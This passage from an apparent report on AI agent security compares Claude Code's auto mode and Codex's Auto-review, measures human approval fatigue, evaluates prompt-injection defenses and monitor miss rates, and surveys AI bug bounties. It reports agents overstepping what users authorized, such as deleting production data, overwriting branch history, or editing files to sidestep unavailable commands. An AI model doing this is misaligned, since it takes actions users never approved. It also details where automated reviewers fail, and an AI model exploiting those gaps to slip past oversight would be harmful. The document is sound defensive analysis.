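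Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write any code for the interpreter to run. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some time bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

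Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) similarly report, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Without an automated reviewer, then, many developers would realistically have no review.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure directly how well people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer.

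Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have helped little. Testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. Testers also blocked a smaller share as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

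The study has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published it in the post that announced auto mode as the new default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and developers guarding their own files might do better. Each tester saw only one swapped command, so the study doesn't show how people behave after a first scare. The commands were out of place in the session as well as dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch for a model that compares each action with the user's request. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful to begin with, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

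People did far better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. But the prompts described each action in plain language, the study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the task, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless shell commands before a bad one. Neither experiment's percentage would transfer easily to an ordinary office.

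Yan also tested ways of asking people for approval less often. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who answered all 18 prompts, so removing a few prompts from a short session didn't make people more attentive. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They had set 81.4% of their rules to "ask", and they usually approved the action when asked.

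Anthropic's remaining comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

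### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while scripted runs still started in Manual. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, which Anthropic tuned mainly for an agent that oversteps while trying to help or misjudges how much an action will affect. The same checks apply to an agent hijacked by an injection.

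A developer might ask Claude Code to update the project's guide and clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in the code's history.

1. Claude reads the guide. Tools that only read or search are on a fixed allowlist and run without review. The user's own narrow rules also apply here, but auto mode suspends any it recognizes as broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the Python rules above.
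2. Before the guide's text enters the context, a probe scans it for injected instructions. If the text looks suspicious, Claude still receives it, with a warning to distrust it and return to what the user asked for.
3. Claude edits the guide. Edits inside the project folder skip the reviewer, because the developer can inspect and undo them through version control.
4. Claude proposes a shell command that would delete a dozen branches from the team's shared server. Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits beyond the project go to the reviewer. A fast filter answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
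5. If the filter flags the command, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it. It checks the command against more than twenty block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user authorized. "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the shared server and the deletion is irreversible, so the reviewer blocks it.
6. Claude gets the refusal with a reason and an instruction not to work around it. It might delete only the developer's local copies, or ask. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. A scripted run, which has nobody to ask, ends.

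The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's prose because it could sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text comes in through them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send credentials to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the call for an upload that the user didn't request.

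The drawback is that the reviewer can't determine where a value came from. If the office assistant used a reviewer like this, the send-mail call would show Maria's address but not whether it came from the sender field or from a stranger's text further down. Anthropic accepted this drawback after trying the alternatives. The reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when its input included prose and tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest of those actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

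When Claude delegates work to another agent, the reviewer first checks the instruction, because the receiving agent would otherwise mistake it for a user's request. Multi-CaMeL addresses the same confusion. The reviewer checks again when the results come back, since the second agent may have read hostile content.

### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic's March 2026 figures come from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

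| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both the filter and the reasoning stage flag it, so the reasoning stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the thefts that the filter had caught.

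Anthropic accepted the extra misses so that people could leave the agent working. A single false block does little harm, since Claude usually finds another way, but after 20 the agent returns to manual approval. With the filter alone, it would reach that limit after roughly 235 harmless actions instead of 5,000.

The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, the reviewer wrongly took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for Claude to overwrite the branch's history.

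Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also added rules against sending data out, which the reviewer should never waive. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic's changes, the reviewer's miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that these rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

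### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Independent tests that concentrate on hard cases have produced much higher miss rates. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file directly. But even among the actions it judged, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

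Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. The test also dates from April, before the later changes. Still, the result weakens the assumption in step 3 above that edits inside a project can safely skip review. Version control helps with source code, but a project folder can also hold files that record the state of live systems.

A reviewer can also miss harm that isn't visible in what it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the build script makes it delete the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

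The Caper system first runs the agent's command in a copy of the workspace with no network connection. It summarizes what the command changed, read or tried to contact, and a model compares this summary with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the reviewer inside Claude Code, 6.9% did, and Caper interfered with only 2% of the harmless versions. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both setups used the same models for the agent and the reviewer, but neither model was Anthropic's, so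 the auto mode figures may not match the product's. The difference between the setups is more informative, and it comes from giving the reviewer better evidence.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as a reviewer without the evidence. Running each allowed command in the copy added around half a second. Caper covers only shell commands and can't undo an email or a payment, so it would not help with the office assistant's replies.

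### What the injection test measured

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic.

| Agent and model | Attack success without a reviewer | Attack success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
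| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

These results are weak evidence of what the reviewer adds for Claude. The models resisted almost every attack even with all prompts bypassed, so auto mode had little left to stop. If the average covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, it amounts to about two successes. The zero is also weaker evidence than it would be from 720 independent attempts, because ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent. As with Opus 5's zero in 129 browser scenarios, the true rate could be higher, in this case up to about 4%.

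Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. In August 2026, outside researchers reported successful attacks on Claude Code in auto mode. One of them, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, paraphrased Anthropic as replying that the mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

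### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks for approval before acting outside it, such as by contacting a new website or editing a file elsewhere. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

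Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without asking for approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
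|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits beyond the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What it reads | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
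| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreach missed | 17% of real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data theft | 0.7% of synthetic injections |

The error rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company wrote its own tests and Anthropic's overreach cases were real. The 0.7% miss rate covers only attacks that ran hostile code, stole secrets or uploaded data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering, Auto-review missed 9.8%, though they judged that most of the missed actions weren't serious enough to block.

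The two companies made opposite choices about tool results. Auto-review can read them, and can occasionally look up missing facts with read-only checks, so it may be able to tell where an address or a job number came from. But hostile text in a tool result then reaches the reviewer as well as the agent. OpenAI's testers were able to mislead Auto-review into approving commands in some cases, and the company doesn't expect this kind of reviewer ever to give firm guarantees.

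There is little outside evidence on Auto-review. In the Trajectory Labs test, it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, which is better evidence that a reviewer helps than anything in the Claude results. However, a competitor of OpenAI paid for the test, which used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools instead of OpenAI's, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterward. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks happen inside the workspace, where Codex doesn't request a review by default.

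Auto-review therefore depends heavily on the sandbox around it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, in which Codex must stay in a sandbox, can reach expected sites, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adding a narrow exception to the sandbox rather than setting the reviewer to approve them.

### When a person should still decide

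Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every command. The tester study suggests that few people keep reading every command for long, so the advice is practical only if there are few approval prompts.

Some companies that use auto mode divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each call by hand. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages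 or emails because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with other people for him.

Claude Code users can require their own approval for specific actions without leaving auto mode. Before consulting the automated reviewer, Claude Code applies any rules that forbid an action or require it to ask the user, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. A developer can let the reviewer handle test runs and file searches and still be asked to approve every deployment.

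An equivalent setting for the office assistant would let it read mail, search files and write drafts without interruption, but require it to ask before sending each message. The user would answer one question per reply, about an action they understand. The approval request should show every recipient, the full text and the contents of the attachment, because a user who sees only "Send reply to Maria?" cannot notice an unfamiliar address in the bcc field.

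## Adding up the costs of several controls

When the office assistant asks before every reply, its user loses a few seconds per message. An employer that also screens tool results, tracks where each address came from and runs an automated reviewer takes on other costs. The costs fall on different people and have no common unit for adding them up.

### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | Example in the office assistant | Who mostly bears it |
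|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks that fail | A filter withholds Maria's email, so nobody sends her the schedule | The user, and Maria |
| Delay | The reply waits while a reviewer reads it | The user, if anyone is waiting |
| Extra tokens | A second model reads every tool result | Whoever pays for the model, usually the employer |
| Interruptions | The assistant asks about an unfamiliar address | The user |
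| Setup and upkeep | Someone keeps the client list and the permitted hosts up to date | The employer, tool authors and model developers |
| Features withheld | The assistant can't fetch a stranger's forecast | The user |

Some controls shift a burden from one group to another. When a developer trains a model to resist injections, users get the protection without waiting longer or answering more questions. CaMeL needs descriptions of tool outputs, which tool authors could write most easily, but the employer often has to write them.

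*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defense that subtracts a fixed direction from the model's activations wherever the model reads a tool result. It needs no extra tokens or second model. On five open-weight models, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models kept at least 93% of their benign utility. They lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the text of a tool result. Whoever runs the model has to apply the defense, so a company that rents its model can't use it, because it can't edit the activations. Russinovich also reports that, on capable models, the defenses that stopped more attacks either lost 22% to 89% of benign utility or required retraining the model.

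### Defenses tested on the same tasks

Three studies from 2026 allow a side-by-side comparison. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. The tasks average about seven steps, and each task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested seven defenses at Amazon against what they call task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing instead of giving it a new one. For example, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a false refund policy, and the agent refunds $1,074.99 when the order record supports only $899.99. The benchmark has 90 such cases, and the results below are averages over five models.

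Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, measured token use and delay on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The table combines the three studies, so figures can be compared within a column but not across a row. Each pair of figures shows attack success first, then benign utility.

| Defense | Open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | Task tampering, five models | Tokens used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
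| None | 37.8% / 53.3% | 17.0% / 95.3% | 1× | 1× |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.2% / 63.3% | 10.4% / 98.5% | 3.5× | Not measured |
| Spotlighting | 27.6% / 55.0% | 15.6% / 98.7% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tool filtering | 4.2% / 8.3% | Not tested | 0.6× | Not measured |
| Progent | 1.7% / 6.7% | 15.4% / 74.9% | 3.7× | 1.2× |
| DRIFT | 0.8% / 30.0% | 7.0% / 88.9% | 4.1× | 7.3× |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 1.3% / 13.3% | Not measured | Not measured |

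On the open-ended tasks, every defense in the table that kept attack success below 5% also reduced the number of tasks completed by at least two-fifths compared with the undefended agent. With GPT-4o, the agent completed none of the tasks when using the ProtectAI filter and 10% when using PIGuard, because both filters misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. With PromptGuard2, it completed 60.0% of tasks when there was no attack but only 20.8% under attack, because that filter discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection, including the information the task needs.

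Progent did little against task tampering and caused about a fifth of ordinary tasks to fail. A tampered call uses a tool that the task requires, with a false amount taken from something the agent had to read, so a policy based on tools and fixed values rarely blocks it. In a sample of runs with the model GLM-5, Progent blocked five of the 64 tampered calls that the agent proposed.

DRIFT's result is the most useful for someone deciding whether to add another layer. One part of DRIFT removes injected text from tool results. Another checks each call against a planned sequence and a list of expected arguments. When Zhang and colleagues ran the text-removal part alone, attack success was 6.6% and benign utility was 98.0%. Adding the plan and the argument checks lowered benign utility by nine points without measurably improving protection against these attacks. The plan might help more against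 attacks that introduce a new task, which it was designed to stop.

A longer system prompt disrupted ordinary work much less. When it specified which sources to trust in each setting, such as platform records over a buyer's claims, attack success fell to 8.9% and agents completed 99.3% of ordinary tasks. The prompt stated the principles the researchers had used to write the cases, so it would probably help less elsewhere. Still, an employer could easily write one for its own office.

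The defenses rank differently by token use than by running time. Progent uses 3.7 times the tokens of an undefended agent but takes only 1.2 times as long. Tool-Guard, which Shi and colleagues designed against poisoned tool descriptions, uses about 1.5 times the tokens but takes 3.7 times as long. It plans each step twice, with different sets of tools, and runs two checks before the call. An employer paying for an overnight job would care more about tokens, while a user waiting for an answer would care more about time. Tool filtering saves tokens because the model reads fewer tool definitions.

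### Why results from different papers don't form a ranking

Progent reports a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table lists its rate as 1.7% on open-ended tasks and 15.4% under task tampering. Comparing the 1.0% with another defense's 7% from the tampering test would make Progent look like the stronger defense on that test, when it is the weaker one.

The choice of tasks alone can change a result severalfold. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn. The choice of model can even reverse an effect. In tests by Yu and colleagues, delimiters and repeated requests raised benign utility on two models and lowered it on a third.

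A filter that completely blocks a fixed attack can still let adaptive attacks through. *AutoDojo* reports a test of the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. Against a fixed attack, the filter cut the success rate from under 10% to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks optimized against the defended agent then succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attack had without the filter.

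Test settings can also favor some defenses. *Heads of Security* (2026) limits each task to 12,288 tokens in total, which penalizes any defense that adds text to the context. In the AgentDyn tests, agents were instructed to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how a defense performs when the user can answer its questions.

Researchers may also configure their own system better than a rival's. Three members of the AgentDyn team helped build DRIFT, which kept the most utility of the four system-level defenses the team tested with GPT-4o. But the same three also helped build PIGuard, which did badly. A fairer comparison would use adaptive attacks and change one variable at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws this method from a 14-model study.

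### What false alarms cost

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. In a session with 200 reviewed actions, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a project with an unusual deployment script could trigger the same error every time the agent runs it. The average would still be 0.8 false blocks per session, but they would fall in fewer sessions, so fewer than 55% would have one.

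How many alarms are real depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one action in 10,000 is hostile and the reviewer catches 94.3% of hostile actions, as auto mode did with synthetic data theft. A million actions would produce these alarms:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | About 94 | About 4,000 |

The reviewer therefore raises about 40 false alarms for each true one. If only one action in 100,000 were hostile, the same reviewer would raise more than 400.

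When the agent can retry, these false alarms waste little time. Anthropic says a false block leads to a single retry. If each retry took ten seconds, 4,000 of them would use about 11 hours of machine time and need no human attention. If a person spent one minute reviewing each false alarm instead, the reviews would take about 67 hours. That person would also learn that the next alarm is almost certainly false, which is how approval fatigue starts.

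Retrying helps only if the agent has another way to do the job. The office assistant has only one way to answer Maria, so if a control wrongly blocks its reply, either the user steps in or Maria gets no answer.

Some defenses rarely interrupt work. *LivePI* (2026) tested a two-layer defense on an agent called OpenClaw, and none of the test attacks succeeded. During 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, of which the defense sent eight for review and blocked one. If a person handled the reviews, they would get about one every 15 tasks. An office with more unusual work would probably need more reviews.

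A reviewer can also look accurate because it passes hard cases to a person. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models on 560 actions that a reviewer should block. One model missed only 1.4% of them if a request for human review counted as a catch. The figure rose to 9.8% if such a request counted as a miss, as it should when nobody is available to answer.

### When two layers fail together

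*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual estimate multiplies the miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, for layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂,

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + φ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their failures. With two 10% layers, this comes to 1% plus φ times 9%. At a correlation of 0 the pair misses 1%, and at a correlation of 1 it misses 10%, so the second layer adds nothing.

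Yang used the same 560 actions to measure how far real reviewers are from being independent. One reviewer was a set of 174 text patterns with no model, and the others were language models that read the proposed action.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one of those models | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

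The two language models together missed nearly five times as many actions as the multiplication predicts. Yang also expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two models were worth about 1.3 layers, and the patterns with one model about 2.1. Four models together were worth fewer than two layers, and choosing models from different companies helped little.

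A layer's accuracy on its own also does not reliably predict how much it adds to the other layers. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three models had missed.

Shared models fail together because the same cases are hard for them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Language models trained on much the same text have this problem too. The paper cites a study of twelve models in which a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

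Layers that read the same input can fail together, even when they use unrelated models. If a filter and a reviewer both read a stranger's email, one plausible sentence may mislead both. Auto mode avoids part of this problem because its reviewer, unlike its probe, doesn't read tool results. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either one. However, the agent and the reviewer both read the user's request, so a vague phrase such as "clean up the PR" can still mislead both.

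Yang's good result for patterns plus a model came from a test with no adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them, which would leave only the model to catch it. Even without such an attacker, the patterns missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems, for which nobody had written rules. The data also didn't rule out some correlation between the two layers' failures. For very strong layers, that correlation may be impossible to measure, because a safeguard that stops nearly every test attack leaves too few failures to compare with another's (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026).

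Extra layers also bring more false alarms, because an alarm from any one of them interrupts the agent. The two language models in the table wrongly flagged 18 and 16 of 379 harmless actions. Running both would produce at least 18 false alarms, and as many as 34 if the models erred on different actions. A second reviewer could therefore add almost all of its own false alarms but much less than its full benefit.

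### A low-risk and a high-risk office assistant

How many of these controls are worth using depends on what a hijacked assistant could do. In a low-risk version, the assistant can see only Maria's messages and one project folder that she is already allowed to read. The worst likely outcome is a schedule sent to the wrong person or an embarrassing reply. In a high-risk version, the assistant can also open payroll files and supplier invoices and make payments.

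| | Low-risk version | High-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Hash each one and ask again if it changes | The same, and allow only tools from the employer's own directory |
| Tools | All four, with the forecast's location restricted to a list of towns | No weather tool; payments only to accounts in the supplier records |
| Tool results | No filter | A probe that adds a warning but withholds nothing |
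| Recipients | Addresses on the client's record pass; any other prompts a question | Addresses on record only, which staff update outside the assistant |
| Execution | Access to one folder | Limited network access, with credentials kept outside the agent |
| Approval | None for known recipients | An automated reviewer, then a person for every message and payment |
| What the employer gives up | Access to other files and instant replies to new contacts | Forecasts, replies to strangers, unattended work, and payments to new suppliers until staff add them |

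Both versions should use a model that does well in recent injection tests. The low-risk version has no filter because the detectors in the comparisons above would stop more ordinary work than the likely damage justifies. In this version, the user answers a question only when a new address comes up. Hostile text could still put a wrong date in a reply, and the employer accepts that risk.

The high-risk version relies mainly on fixed rules for recipients, payees and network access. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into such limits, because any probabilistic defense sometimes misses. The automated reviewer, like auto mode's, reads no tool results, so it shares less input with the agent. A second model-based reviewer would probably add less than the fixed rules do. If a payroll clerk sends 20 messages a day and spends 30 seconds checking each, approval takes ten minutes a day.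 The approval requirement also means the clerk can't leave the assistant to send reminders overnight.

An employer that needs both project and payroll work done can run two assistants with separate sessions and credentials. The project assistant can then fetch forecasts from a third-party weather server without having access to the payroll, and the payroll assistant never reads the server's replies. The user has to switch between assistants, and a request that needs both, such as paying a contractor only if rain didn't cancel the site visit, has to be split in two, with a person passing the answer from one assistant to the other.

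## Which injection findings vendors accept, reward and publish

An employer that buys an AI office assistant usually can't repair the software, so it depends on the vendor to fix flaws and to announce the ones that customers must act on. Many flaws reach vendors through bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reports. Vendors have paid for serious injection findings without publishing an advisory.

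### From report to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain email makes the office assistant send the payroll file to a stranger, and reports this to the vendor. The finding can stop at any of six stages.

| Stage | What the vendor does | Why an injection finding may stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Checks the finding against the program's rules | The rules exclude it, for example as a jailbreak |
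| Triage | Tries to reproduce the attack and rates its severity | The attack works only sometimes, or the vendor already knows the pattern |
| Fix | Changes the product | The vendor blames language models in general and sees nothing specific to change |
| Reward | Pays according to the harm shown | Someone else reported the same underlying flaw first |
| CVE | Assigns a public identifier | The vendor decides that the behavior isn't a vulnerability |
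| Advisory | Tells customers which versions have the flaw and what to do | The vendor edits its documentation instead |

A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. Security teams and their scanning tools use it to check for vulnerable versions. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability partly as a condition that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Many vendors assign identifiers for their own products, and the rules give them the first opportunity. If a finding is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if it is, has someone else assign the identifier. A vendor's refusal isn't final, although a researcher with an unpublished finding has to go through a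 dispute procedure.

Triage is harder for injection than for most bugs because the same input can produce different results. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that when Google staff can't reproduce an attack, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, they would need about 300 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Still, about one in six of the more than 140 reports in the program's first year led to a product change, about the same rate as in Google's other bounties.

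Triage teams also have more reports to read. Participants in a July 2026 CVE Program forum said AI-assisted discovery adds work at every stage from triage to CVE assignment (CVE Program, 2026). Anthropic now requires a working demonstration with each report and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

### What four programs pay for

Google started a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March. The table compares both programs with Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, and with Anthropic's rules of May 2026.

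| Program | What qualifies | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Indirect injection that steals sensitive data or takes unauthorized actions | Direct injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues |
| OpenAI | Hijacking a victim's agent so that it leaks data or does harm, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact |
| Microsoft | Reproducible flaws of at least moderate severity | Injection that affects only the attacker, and leaks of the system prompt |
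| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, with a working demonstration | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

Google's top reward, up to $20,000, is for unauthorized actions that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Multipliers can raise a single payment to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email.

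*Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a 2026 conference presentation by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection among the risks the program covers. Reports of the program's launch stated that prompt injection was out of scope, but that is true only of direct injection.

Microsoft offers bounties of $250 to $30,000, depending mostly on the type of security flaw. Code injection can earn $30,000, while information disclosure earns at most $12,000. An email that made Copilot leak a file would probably count as information disclosure, whatever role the model played. The workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a separate bounty for about a month in early 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft considers reports outside its bounties under a general award policy.

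Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection by name. The company offers $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, and it ranks flaws in its GitHub integrations lower unless they reach more important systems. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to a separate program, which requires a non-disclosure agreement. Google also pays researchers only if they notify it before publishing, but Brown and Jaycox describe its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence".

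### A victim, a harm, a reliable result and something to fix

The four programs word their rules differently but apply much the same tests. One test is whether the attack harms anyone other than the attacker. Most programs will reject a report in which the office assistant's own user types a prompt that makes it reveal its instructions. An attack in which a stranger's email makes the assistant send the payroll file meets this test, because it harms both the user and the employer.

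The harm must also be concrete. OpenAI asks for a harmful action or a leak, and for "plausible and material harm" when an agent does something OpenAI's rules don't list. A false date in the assistant's answer, which many of the defenses described earlier would let through, would be harder to get accepted because, although it has a victim, no private data leaks and the assistant takes no unauthorized action. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before October 2025, were broader and accepted injections into tools whose answers directly affected decisions about victims.

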